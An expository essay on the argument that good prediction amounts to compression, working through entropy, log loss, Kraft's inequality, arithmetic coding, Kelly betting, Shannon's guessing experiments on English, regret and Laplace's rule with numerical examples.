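# Prediction as compression, and what a good predictor must learn

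## The argument from prediction to learned structure

In information theory and machine learning, prediction means assigning probabilities to what comes next based on what came before. A weather service does this for rain, a phone keyboard for the next word, and a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text) for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers have long asked whether a system that predicts its data well must have captured the process that produces the data. For example, if a program forecasts a chess player's moves about as well as anyone could, it might contain something that corresponds to the rules of chess and the player's plans, or it might forecast equally well in some other way.

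The usual argument for the first answer relies on data compression, which means storing data in fewer bits than they originally took up. The argument has four premises, each plausible on its own, and uses a few terms, most of which come from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory in 1948.

### Sources, surprise and entropy

A source is whatever produces the data, such as a coin, a thermometer, or a person typing. We can describe a source by a probability distribution ("heads with probability 0.9") or by a program that computes the data. A predictor has access only to the data. For each new item, it makes a probability forecast, which gives every possible outcome a number so that the numbers add up to one.

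A forecast of 90% heads is not simply wrong when tails comes up, so it needs a graded score. The standard score is the surprise of the outcome, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the forecast gave that outcome. Machine-learning researchers call this log loss. An outcome forecast at one half carries one bit of surprise, one forecast at one eighth carries three, one forecast as certain carries none, and one forecast as impossible carries infinitely many. The score uses a logarithm so that surprises add when the probabilities of successive events multiply. For example, any particular result of two fair coin tosses has probability one quarter, and its surprise is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, one from each toss.

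Entropy is the average surprise of a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities, and no predictor can average less. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, this predictor gets 0.15 bits of surprise from heads and 3.32 from tails, an average of 0.469 bits per toss. A predictor that gives heads a 50% chance averages 1 bit per toss. One that gives heads a 99% chance averages 0.68, because each of the rare tails now brings 6.6 bits. The excess over the entropy, 0.53 bits in the first case and 0.21 in the second, is the KL divergence, the extra surprise from predicting with the wrong distribution.

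### Lossless and lossy compression

A lossless compressor, such as the one used for zip archives, lets the recipient restore the original bit for bit. A lossy compressor discards data that people are unlikely to miss. Mahoney (2006) explains in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that JPEG images store colour at a lower resolution than brightness because the eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour. Mahoney also estimates that good-quality compressed speech takes about 8,000 bits per second, and that transcribing the words and compressing the text could in theory reduce this to about 20, though the speaker's voice would be lost.

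No lossless compressor can shorten every string. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so any compressor must fail to shorten at least one string of each length. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling is Compression* that engineers therefore tailor compressors to one kind of data, and that these compressors do badly on other kinds. A compressor has to favour some data over others, which amounts to predicting that those data are more likely to occur.

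The argument from prediction to structure uses lossless compression throughout, partly because lossless compressors can be compared by file length, whereas a lossy compressor needs a human judge to decide whether the restored version is good enough. Apparent noise may also contain structure. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who funds a standing prize for the shortest lossless archive of one gigabyte of Wikipedia, gives an example in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. Typing y for z depends on the keyboard layout, which varies by country, so typing errors probably correlate with the kind of article they occur in. Finding this correlation would let a compressor produce a shorter file, but it would miss the correlation if it silently corrected the errors.

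### The four premises

1. A good predictor is a short code.
2. The shortest code for the data uses every regularity in them.
3. To use a regularity, a system must represent it.
4. Those regularities are the ones by which the source works.

It follows that a good predictor represents its source.

Theorems support Premise 1. A code can compress data by giving likely outcomes short codewords. For the biased coin, we can group the tosses in pairs and write 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. Two heads come up 81% of the time, so the average is 1.29 bits per pair, or 0.645 per toss, compared with one bit per toss without compression. Longer blocks bring the average closer to the entropy of 0.469 bits per toss. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a code at most two bits longer than the predictor's total surprise over all the data.

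*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) had shown the principle with a human predictor. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and got 89 of 129 letters right on the first attempt. Shannon wrote a dash for each correct guess and the true letter for each miss. The whole passage can be recovered from the resulting line, because a second predictor that made exactly the same guesses could turn every dash back into a letter. A sender and receiver with the same predictor therefore only need to transmit the missed letters and their positions.

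In premise 2, a regularity is any feature of the data that some predictor can use to shorten its code. The shortest code uses every regularity that saves more bits than it takes to state, because a code that left one out could be shortened by using it. A regularity usually meets this condition over long data, since it is stated only once while the saving keeps growing.

If all 26 letters of English were equally likely, encoding each one would take 4.70 bits. Shannon calculated that knowing how often each letter occurs reduces this to 4.14 bits, knowing which letters tend to follow which (H after T, U after Q) reduces it to 3.56, and statistics on triples reduce it to about 3.3. He also had people guess the next letter after seeing up to 100 preceding ones, and estimated from their guesses that long-range effects reduce the figure to about one bit. The drop from 3.3 bits to one must come from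 other regularities of English, such as its vocabulary, its grammar or the subject of a paragraph.

Some regularities do not show up in frequency counts. Hutter's example is a string of a thousand digits beginning 14159, which looks random and incompressible to anyone who does not recognise the digits of π after the decimal point. Someone who does can replace the string with a short program that also gives the next digit. The length of the shortest program that outputs a string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute it in general, but it serves as the ideal in this argument, and Hutter describes it as the ultimate compressor, one that finds all regularities.

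Premise 3 moves from codes to what is inside a predictor. If a predictor uses a regularity, that regularity must affect its forecasts, so something inside the predictor must carry it. This is "representing" in the weakest sense of the word. The Hutter Prize page illustrates the point with a sentence from a Wikipedia article on markup languages from which Hutter has removed twelve words. A reader can restore "HTML" and "XML" in one place by matching patterns, because both words appear before "documents" a little earlier. Another gap gives the number of types of character reference, and the sentence then lists the types, numeric and character entity. Hutter argues that filling in "two" there takes some understanding of counting. By premise 3, a program that reliably filled such gaps would have to contain something that counts, though it would not need to be able to report this. Similarly, Shannon's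 subjects had an enormous but only implicit knowledge of the statistics of English.

Premise 4 links the data to the world. The premise is that data have regularities because of how their source works, so a code that has found all the regularities has found how the source works. It generalises from cases such as Johannes Kepler's laws, which compressed Tycho Brahe's long tables of planetary positions into a few ellipses and some small errors. The planets do move very nearly on ellipses, but Kepler's laws contain nothing about gravity. Anyone who relies on the premise therefore has to settle whether "how the source works" covers only the pattern in its behaviour or also the mechanism that produces it.

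The argument also has a gap between its premises. Premise 1 is about good predictors, but premise 2 is about the shortest possible code, so a defender has to add that a predictor close to the optimum has found most of what the shortest code uses. Neither premise limits computation, so the shortest code might be one that no realistic machine could find.

### Who has held it, and what they took it to show

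Ray Solomonoff gave the idea its first general form. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he treated almost every problem of induction as the extrapolation of one very long sequence of symbols, and in one of his models he set the prior probability of a sequence by the lengths of the programs that output it. In a 2003 abstract, included in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he called the method "guaranteed to discover any describable regularities in a body of data" and said it needs only a relatively small sample. This is premise 2 in its strongest form. Solomonoff wanted the method to give good probabilities. In a 1997 abstract, he wrote that such methods need only be judged by whether they work, and that their agreement with our intuitions about induction is peripheral.

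In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney argued that optimal text compression is a harder problem than Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. His later rationale starts with a machine that can compute the probability P(s) that people give to any string of text s. For a question q and a possible answer a, the machine can then compute P(a | q) = P(qa)/P(q), where qa is the question followed by the answer, and draw its replies from that distribution. Its replies have the same distribution as a person's, so the judge cannot tell the two apart. The derivation assumes that the judge and the human contestant share one language model, and Mahoney argues that relaxing this assumption only helps the machine. The argument concerns only what the machine would write and needs no premise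 about its internal representations.

Hutter argues that better compression gives better prediction, and that an agent that predicts its environment well can choose its actions well. He therefore counts compression as one of the two key ingredients of intelligence, along with the pursuit of goals. For this reason, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* offers money to encourage progress toward artificial general intelligence. Hutter also argues that a program that can reconstruct missing text as well as a human should count as understanding the text as well as a human does.

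In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, claimed to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He said that the statistics of text come from people, who have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that all of these could be deduced from next-token prediction. In a talk the same year, recorded in the machine-made transcript *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he gave a reason to expect this kind of learning to be useful. If two files are joined and compressed together, a good enough compressor will use the patterns in one to shorten the other, and the saving over compressing them separately measures the structure they share. If one file is raw text and the other is a task that somebody cares about, the saving is what the text contributes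 to the task. In a later interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever said that inadequate generalisation might be one reason why models' test scores run ahead of their real-world performance. That remark concerns the models that companies had trained, and does not refute the principle.

The argument still attracts interest. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) describe the link between intelligence and compression as a long-standing hypothesis in artificial intelligence and neuroscience. They set out to develop a theory of it because much of the recent support had come from experiments.

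### A coin, a pseudorandom generator and a cellular automaton

Three simple sources put different kinds of pressure on the premises.

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a single regularity, its bias. A predictor that doesn't know the bias can learn it by counting. In a thousand tosses, heads will come up about 900 times, give or take ten or so, which gives the bias to within about a percentage point. A good code can then store the thousand tosses in about 470 bits, and no code can do noticeably better on average. The bias is the only fact about the coin that helps with prediction, and a predictor can learn it without learning why the coin favours heads, for instance because the metal is bent.

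A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. Cryptographers conjecture that such programs exist, but nobody has proved it. Mahoney gives a practical substitute, a billion zero bytes encrypted with the standard cipher AES-256 under the key "foobar". The recipe fits on one line, but its output is eight billion bits that look like fair coin tosses to anyone without the key. Compressing them would require guessing the key or breaking the cipher. The source is simple and the data are, in one sense, completely regular, since a predictor that had the key could predict every bit with certainty.

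A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that a fixed rule repeatedly updates all at once. In the elementary kind, a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can take eight patterns, so a table of eight entries specifies the whole rule. There are 256 possible tables, which researchers refer to by number. An automaton can serve as a data source if its first row is filled at random, the rule is applied repeatedly, and the rows are output in order. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use rules 15, 30 and 54 to compare what an observer with limited computation can learn from data.

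The three tables are equally short, but the automata behave very differently. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so every row is the previous one shifted one step to the right and inverted. Rule 30, starting from a single 1, grows an irregular triangle whose central column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues without any evident pattern. Rule 54 produces a regular background across which small shapes travel and collide. A predictor that sees complete rows and has the right table needs bits only for the first row. A predictor that sees only some of the rows has to run the rule forward through the gaps or find a method that takes less computation. Finzi and colleagues expect an observer with limited computation to use such a method, learning the kinds of shapes and how they move, neither of which appears in the table's eight entries.

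## Probabilities as code lengths

Premise 1, that a good predictor is a short code, rests on a few theorems from the late 1940s and 1950s. Together they show how to convert any probability into a number of bits and back, which works because there are few short codewords.

### The budget for codewords

A binary code assigns a string of bits, a codeword, to each possible message. When we send several messages, we write their codewords without separators, so the receiver must be able to tell where each one ends. A prefix code guarantees this because no codeword is the beginning of another. Roos's *Information-Theoretic Modeling* contrasts the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, which form a prefix code, with 0, 01, 011 and 0111, which do not, because 0 begins all the others. A receiver can still decode the second set, since a 0 always marks the start of a new codeword, but may have to wait for the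 next codeword to begin before knowing that the current one has ended.

Leon Kraft showed in 1949 that the codeword lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … of any prefix code satisfy

2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + … ≤ 1.

To see why, we can put "0." in front of a codeword and read it as the start of a binary fraction. The codeword 10 covers every number whose binary expansion begins 0.10, which is the interval from 1/2 up to 3/4. A codeword of ℓ bits covers an interval of width 2^(−ℓ). If one codeword is a prefix of another, the longer one's interval lies inside the shorter one's; otherwise the two intervals do not overlap. In a prefix code no two intervals overlap, and all of them lie between 0 and 1, so their widths add up to at most 1. For 0, 10, 110 and 111 the widths are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1.

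Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix code. If we sort the lengths from shortest to longest and lay the intervals side by side, starting at 0, every interval begins at a multiple of its own width. Each interval therefore consists of exactly the fractions that begin with a particular string of ℓ bits, which is the codeword.

In *Symbol Codes*, MacKay (2003) illustrates this with a supermarket where a codeword of ℓ bits costs 2^(−ℓ) and the shopper has a budget of 1. A one-bit codeword uses half the budget, and a ten-bit codeword uses less than a thousandth of it.

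Brockway McMillan extended the inequality in 1956 to every uniquely decodable code, including ones like Roos's second set, for which the sum is 15/16. A short proof by Jack Karush raises the sum S to the power m. The expansion of Sᵐ has one term 2^(−n) for each sequence of m codewords, where n is the total length of the sequence. Because the code is uniquely decodable, different sequences give different bit strings, so at most 2ⁿ of them have total length n, and their terms add up to at most 1. The total length is at most m times the length of the longest codeword, so Sᵐ is at most that number too. If S were greater than 1, Sᵐ would grow exponentially with m and eventually exceed this bound, which grows only linearly. Other uniquely decodable codes therefore cannot achieve shorter codewords than prefix codes, so we lose nothing by considering only prefix codes.

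### Converting lengths and probabilities

A code that gives each message x a codeword of ℓ(x) bits can be turned into a probability distribution. Set q(x) = 2^(−ℓ(x)) for each message. By Kraft's inequality, these numbers add up to at most 1, and if the sum is less than 1, we can scale them up to make it 1.

A forecast q can also be converted into a code. Each message x gets a codeword whose length ℓ(x) is log₂(1/q(x)) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up ensures that 2^(−ℓ(x)) is at most q(x), so these values sum to at most 1 and a prefix code with those lengths exists. Each codeword is less than one bit longer than the surprise of its message.

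Even a code designed without reference to probability therefore implies a probability distribution. The audio format FLAC uses Rice coding, which, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) notes, amounts to assuming a fixed geometric distribution, in which each value is less likely than the previous one by a constant factor. If the audio follows some other distribution, the files are longer than necessary.

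The same conversion works for predictors that forecast one symbol at a time, because the surprise of a string is the sum of the surprises of its symbols. A code for whole strings also gives next-symbol forecasts. The probability of a candidate symbol is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(x)) over all strings that begin with the symbols seen so far followed by that candidate, divided by the sum over all strings that begin with the symbols seen so far. Every code therefore defines a predictor, though there may be no fast program for computing the sums.

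### The source coding theorem and KL divergence

Suppose a source produces message x with probability p(x) and has entropy H. Shannon's source coding theorem states that every uniquely decodable code has an average length of at least H, and that some prefix code has an average length below H + 1. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) states the theorem for a channel that carries C bits per second. We can send the source's symbols over this channel at any rate below C/H per second, but not at any rate above it.

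The second half follows from rounding log₂(1/p(x)) up to a whole number of bits, which adds less than one bit to each message. Treating a block of N symbols as a single message spreads this overhead over the block, so for independent symbols the average code length is less than H + 1/N bits per symbol.

For the first half, Myllymäki and Tirri (2005), in *Three Concepts*, turn the code back into a distribution. Let z be the Kraft sum of the code, and let q(x) = 2^(−ℓ(x))/z, so that the q(x) add up to exactly 1. Then ℓ(x) = log₂(1/q(x)) + log₂(1/z). Averaging over the source gives

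average length = Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x)) + log₂(1/z).

The first term is the cross-entropy, the average surprise of someone who forecasts with q while the source follows p. Subtracting the entropy from it leaves Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)), which is the KL divergence from the previous section, now written out. The average length of any code therefore splits into three parts:

average length = entropy + KL divergence + log₂(1/z).

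The last part is the extra length from unused budget, and it is never negative because z is at most 1. The KL divergence is never negative either. Since ln t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, the negative of the divergence in nats, Σ p(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)), is at most Σ (q(x) − p(x)), which is zero because p and q each sum to 1. The divergence is zero only when q = p. The average code length is therefore at least the entropy, and equals it only if the code uses the whole budget and its lengths match the true probabilities. Shannon's example of such a code has four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. Its average length is 7/4 bits, which equals the entropy.

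This lower bound applies to the average code length. Any single string can have a one-bit codeword if the codewords of all the others are made longer, so one short file proves little about a code designed after seeing that file. A code fixed in advance can encode x in fewer than log₂(1/p(x)) bits only by luck, and the Kraft inequality limits how likely a large saving is. The ratio 2^(−ℓ(x))/p(x), averaged over the source, is at most the Kraft sum, which is at most 1. The probability that the ratio reaches 2ᵏ, meaning that the code saves at least k bits, is therefore at most 2^(−k). For a saving of 20 bits, that probability is less than one in a million.

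Entropy also depends on the distribution we assume for the source. A machine that computes the digits of π can produce only one message, so Shannon assigned it zero entropy and noted that nobody needs a channel to transmit its output. An engineer who ignores this and treats the digits as random needs log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits for each digit.

### Arithmetic coding

Rounding up to whole bits adds proportionally little to long messages and a lot to short ones. The Stanford Data Compression Class's *Arithmetic coding* illustrates this with a source of two symbols with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, like the biased coin. The best prefix code for single symbols uses the codewords 0 and 1, which saves nothing because every symbol still takes one bit. Coding the tosses in pairs or longer blocks helps, as the previous section showed, but the table of codewords doubles with every toss added to the block. Arithmetic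 coding treats the entire string as one block without building the table.

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a weather forecaster that gives sun a probability of 0.5 on the first day and 0.8 on any day after a sunny one. The sender wants to transmit "sun, sun, rain". Sun always takes the lower part of the current interval and rain the upper part.

1. The interval starts as [0, 1), the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. Sun has probability 0.5, so the first day narrows it to [0, 0.5).
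2. After a sunny day, sun takes the lower 80% of the interval, which narrows it to [0, 0.4).
3. On the third day, sun would take [0, 0.32). Rain takes the rest, [0.32, 0.4).

The final interval has width 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, the probability the forecaster gave to the whole string. The sender needs a codeword whose interval fits inside this one. The midpoint is 0.36, or 0.0101110… in binary. Its first five bits, 01011, cover the numbers from 0.34375 up to 0.375, which all lie within the final interval, so the sender transmits 01011.

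The receiver reads the codeword as 0.34375 and repeats the same divisions. The number is below 0.5, so the first day was sunny. It is below 0.4, so the second was too. It is not below 0.32, so the third was rainy. The receiver stops there because the sender and receiver agreed beforehand that the message would cover three days. A special end-of-message symbol could also tell the receiver when to stop.

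The three days' surprises of 1, 0.32 and 2.32 bits total 3.64 bits, and the codeword has five bits. In general, Mazor and colleagues define the arithmetic code of a string x as the first k bits of the midpoint of its interval, where k is log₂(1/q(x)) rounded up, plus one. The codeword's interval contains this midpoint and is at most half as wide as the string's interval, so it lies entirely inside the string's interval. Different strings have separate intervals, so the code is a prefix code. Rounding adds less than one bit and the extra bit adds one, so the length is less than log₂(1/q(x)) + 2.

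This overhead of at most two bits applies once to the whole string, however long it is. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model's forecasts narrow the interval for the four words "I trust in thee" to [0.3728, 0.3820). The string's surprise is therefore 6.8 bits, so its codeword needs at most eight.

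The sender can also start transmitting before the message ends. After the first sunny day, the interval is the lower half of the line, so the first bit must be 0 and can be sent immediately. Real computers round their arithmetic, which can lengthen the code, but Delétang and colleagues put the extra length for n symbols at B-bit precision on the order of n·2^(−B) bits. With 32-bit arithmetic and a billion symbols, n·2^(−B) is about a quarter of a bit.

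A stricter condition is that the sender and receiver compute identical forecasts. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, explain why neural networks often fail to meet it. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, which changes the rounding. If a slight difference makes the receiver decode one token wrongly, every later forecast starts from the wrong context and the rest of the message is lost. Adler and Tang round the probabilities into bins and send helper bits so that both machines use the same distribution, which makes the file somewhat longer.

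Language models train by minimising their average surprise on text, so the training loss measures compressed size. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* therefore estimates compression rates from the model's loss, without running a coder. The compressed size excludes the model itself, which the receiver must already have.

### A wrong forecast over a thousand tosses

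A forecaster who knows that the coin lands heads nine times in ten needs an average of 0.469 bits to encode each toss. One who gives heads a probability of 0.8 needs 0.9 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.290 + 0.232 = 0.522 bits. The difference of 0.053 bits is the KL divergence. Over a thousand tosses, the average code lengths are 469 and 522 bits, and arithmetic coding adds at most two bits to either.

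The 53 extra bits also correspond to a ratio of probabilities. The first forecaster gave a sequence with exactly 900 heads a probability nearly 2^53 times as high as the second did, a factor of almost nine quadrillion. The ratio is this large because surprises add up over the whole sequence, even though the difference on any one toss is too small to notice.

### Why accuracy is a different measure

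Both forecasters would bet on heads every time and be right on 90% of tosses. So would a forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.51, but that forecaster's code would use 977 bits per thousand tosses. Accuracy depends only on which outcome a forecaster ranks first, whereas a code must assign a length to every outcome, including the ones the forecaster thinks unlikely.

The two measures can even rank forecasters in opposite orders. Someone who gives heads 0.49 bets on tails and is right on only 10% of tosses, yet pays about 1,023 bits per thousand. Someone who gives heads 0.9999 is right on 90% and pays about 1,329, because each of the hundred tails costs 13.3 bits. (Neither does as well as sending the raw tosses, at 1,000 bits.)

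Entropy and error rate do constrain each other, though loosely. One limit comes from building a code out of a guesser. Suppose the best possible guesser is wrong a fraction π of the time, and there are M possible symbols. Give the guess a probability of 1 − π and share π equally among the other M − 1 symbols. The average surprise of this forecast is h(π) + π log₂(M − 1), where h(π) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability π. No forecast averages less than the entropy, so

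H ≤ h(π) + π log₂(M − 1).

This is Fano's inequality, and it means that a source with high entropy forces every guesser to make mistakes.

Feder and Merhav (1994), in *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability*, worked out the tight upper limit on the best guesser's error rate π at a given entropy H. The worst cases are toss-ups between i equally likely symbols, or mixtures of these. A toss-up has π = (i − 1)/i and H = log₂ i, which gives the points (π, H) = (0, 0), (1/2, 1), (2/3, 1.58) and so on. Straight lines between these points form the boundary, since a source can be in one kind of toss-up part of the time and another kind the rest. The first line has slope 2 and the later ones are steeper, so H ≥ 2π, and the best guesser is wrong at most H/2 of the time. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) also credits Kovalevsky, Tebbe and Dwyer,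 and Ho and Verdú with upper limits on the error rate in terms of entropy.

The limits can be far apart. Shannon estimated the entropy of English at about one bit per letter, which, with 26 letters, is compatible with a best error rate anywhere from 11% to 50%. The rate is 11% if the likeliest letter always has a probability of 89% and the other 25 share the rest equally, and 50% if every letter is a choice between two equally likely letters. Shannon's subject, guessing one passage, missed 31%. The limits meet at the extremes, since the best guesser never errs at zero entropy and no guesser beats chance at the maximum entropy, log₂ M. Between the extremes, narrowing the range requires more information than the error rate. *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds* (2014) tightens Feder and Merhav's limit by also using the probability of the second-likeliest outcome.

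Feder and Merhav's limit concerns the best possible guesser, but a cruder limit applies to any predictor. When a predictor's top guess is wrong, the outcome that occurred had a forecast probability of at most one half, because the top guess had at least as much. The surprise was therefore at least one bit, so a predictor with an average log loss of 0.1 bits guesses wrong at most one time in ten. A low error rate does not limit log loss in the same way. A forecaster who is right about the coin 90% of the time can have an arbitrarily large log loss by giving tails a small enough probability.

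## Betting, compression and prediction when the source is unknown

A forecaster can also use its probabilities to place bets, and the winnings measure the same quantity as log loss and code length. John Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) shows how this works for a gambler who bets on a series of chance events and reinvests everything.

### Proportional betting

Suppose a bookmaker pays o(x) for each unit staked on outcome x if x occurs, and nothing otherwise. The gambler divides all the money among the possible outcomes and puts a share b(x) on each, so the shares add up to 1. If x occurs, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by b(x) × o(x). Starting from one unit, the wealth after n rounds is the product of these factors, and taking logarithms gives

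log₂(final wealth) = log₂(total odds) − [log₂(1/b(x₁)) + … + log₂(1/b(xₙ))],

where the total odds are the product of the odds on the outcomes that occurred. The shares are a probability forecast, and the bracket is the total surprise of that forecast, which arithmetic coding matches to within two bits. The logarithm of final wealth is therefore the logarithm of the total odds minus the code length. This holds for any bets and any sequence of outcomes, with no assumption about the source.

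On a coin at 2-for-1 odds, the total odds after n tosses are 2ⁿ, so the base-2 logarithm of wealth is n minus the code length, which is the number of bits the code saves. A gambler who has turned one unit into 1,024 could have shortened the record of the tosses by ten bits. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, gives the saving in whole bits as the logarithm of the final wealth, rounded down.

If the outcomes have probabilities p(x), the average surprise of the bets is the entropy of p plus the KL divergence of b from p. The odds contribute the same amount however the gambler bets, so the logarithm of wealth grows fastest when the divergence is zero, which means b = p. This is Kelly's rule of proportional betting: put on each outcome a share of wealth equal to its probability, whatever the odds. (If the bookmaker takes a cut, it can be better to hold some money back. At 2-for-1 on a coin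 there is no cut, and holding money back has the same effect as betting half of it on each side.)

For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the rule puts 90% on heads and 10% on tails. Heads multiplies wealth by 1.8 and tails by 0.2, so the logarithm of wealth grows by

0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits per toss,

which is one bit minus the entropy of 0.469. After a thousand tosses with 900 heads, one unit has become 2^531. A gambler who puts 80% on heads ends with about 2^478, behind by the same factor of 2^53 that separated the two forecasters' probabilities in the previous section. One who puts 99.99% on heads backs the right side just as often and ends with 2^(−329) of a unit.

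Staking everything on heads gives the highest average wealth, since each toss multiplies the average by 1.8. But the gambler still has money after a thousand tosses only if every one lands heads, which has probability about 10^(−46). Kelly's gambler accepts a lower average in exchange for a growth rate that is almost certain in the long run.

Kelly's own example was a gambler who receives tips over a private wire. Suppose the coin is fair, but the tips, which arrive before betting closes, are right 90% of the time. The gambler should put 90% of his money on the tipped side and 10% on the other, and his wealth again grows by 0.531 bits per toss. This is also the wire's information rate in Shannon's sense. Kelly pointed out that this rate had previously had a meaning only for people designing codes, whereas here it has one for a gambler who uses no code.

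### Guessing and betting on English

The estimate that English has about one bit of entropy per letter came from a longer version of Shannon's guessing game. A subject who guessed wrong kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and only 8 took more than five. Like the line of dashes in the simpler game, the list of numbers determines the text.

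Shannon had a subject guess the letters in a hundred samples of fifteen letters from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*, using frequency tables and a dictionary. In a separate test, the subject saw a hundred letters of preceding text before guessing. With no context, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. The subject's first guess was right 47% of the time after three letters, 60% after fourteen, and 80% after a hundred.

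Let qᵢ be the fraction of letters that take i guesses. A code for the list of guess counts is also a code for the text, and encoding each count separately takes an average of Σ qᵢ log₂(1/qᵢ) bits, so the entropy per letter is at most this average. For given values of qᵢ, the entropy is lowest if the possible next letters are equally likely in every context, though their number can vary between contexts. This gives a lower limit of Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i. With a hundred letters of context, the upper limit was 1.3 bits per letter and the lower limit was 0.6.

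These figures are rough. Shannon's upper limit rises from 1.7 to 2.1 bits between thirteen and fourteen letters, which is sampling error, because extra context cannot raise the entropy. The lower limit also assumes an ideal guesser, though Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the formula's result was below the true entropy by more than enough to offset the subject's mistakes.

More text would not close the gap between 0.6 and 1.3, because the guess numbers record the order of the subject's preferences and leave out the confidence behind them. A subject who is 99% sure of a letter and one who is 30% sure both score a 1. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, recovered the missing information by having subjects bet. Each character was one of 26 letters or a space and paid 27-for-1, so a subject who spread the money evenly would break even.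 By the identity above, a subject who ends with wealth S after n characters has a code length per character of

log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S,

where log₂ 27 is 4.75 bits. Twelve students and professors at Stanford bet on 75 characters from the same biography. They had the book up to that point and statistical aids, and spent about five hours each. Kontoyiannis (1996), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, gives their individual results as 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character, and between 1.25 and 1.35 when Cover and King combined the bets. At 1.34 bits, one unit of stake would have grown to about 2^256.

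When a bettor's probabilities differ from the true ones, the method overestimates the entropy, on average by the KL divergence between the two. The small sample is a larger weakness. Kontoyiannis used a computer to estimate entropy from how far each stretch of text repeats earlier text. On five 75-character pieces of Jane Austen's sentences, the results ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits, so a single passage of that length is a poor basis for estimating the entropy of a book, let alone of English.

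### Regret

Suppose an investor had divided one unit equally among Cover and King's twelve subjects at the start, without knowing who would bet best. The final sum would be the average of the twelve fortunes, which is at least one twelfth of the largest. The investor would therefore finish at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits behind the best subject, or about 0.05 bits per character over 75 characters. This raises the best subject's 1.29 bits per character to at most 1.34, the figure obtained by averaging the winnings.

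The 3.6 bits are an upper limit on the investor's regret, which is the number of extra bits a predictor needs compared with the best member of a reference class on the same data. Splitting the stake is equivalent to predicting with a weighted mixture of the members' forecasts, where each member's weight increases with the probability it gave to the data so far. A mixture that starts with equal weights on M predictors has a regret of at most log₂ M bits, however long the data are.

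Regret needs a reference class because, as Merhav and Feder point out in *Universal Prediction* (1998), every sequence has a perfect predictor, the one that forecasts exactly that sequence with certainty. Choosing that predictor takes as much information as the sequence contains. Merhav and Feder distinguish two settings. In the first, a member of the class generates the data, and the predictor is judged by its average regret against that true source, which coding theorists call redundancy. In the second, the data are an arbitrary fixed sequence, and the predictor competes with whichever member of the class fits it best in hindsight.

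### Laplace's rule and the cost of a parameter

Mixtures also work for infinite classes. Take all coins, with every probability of heads θ between 0 and 1, and give them equal weight. A particular sequence of n tosses with m heads has probability θᵐ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ under each coin, and averaging over θ gives

m!(n − m)!/(n + 1)! = 1/[(n + 1) × C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of sequences of n tosses with m heads. To forecast the next toss, we divide the mixture's probability for the sequence followed by heads by its probability for the sequence alone. Everything cancels except

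P(heads) = (m + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule, which is to count heads and tails as if one of each had already occurred. The forecast for heads is 1/2 before the first toss, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. If the first tosses were all heads, the plain frequency m/n would give tails a probability of zero, and the log loss would be infinite when the first tail appeared.

For 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the formula splits the code length into two parts. The number of heads has 1,001 possible values, equally likely under the mixture, so stating it takes log₂ 1001 = 10.0 bits. Identifying the sequence among those with 900 heads takes log₂ C(1000, 900) = 464.4 bits. The total is 474.4 bits, against 469.0 for the best coin in hindsight, so the regret is 5.4 bits. A gambler who bet by Laplace's rule would finish with about one fortieth of the wealth of one who knew the bias, though both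 would have multiplied their money by more than 2^525.

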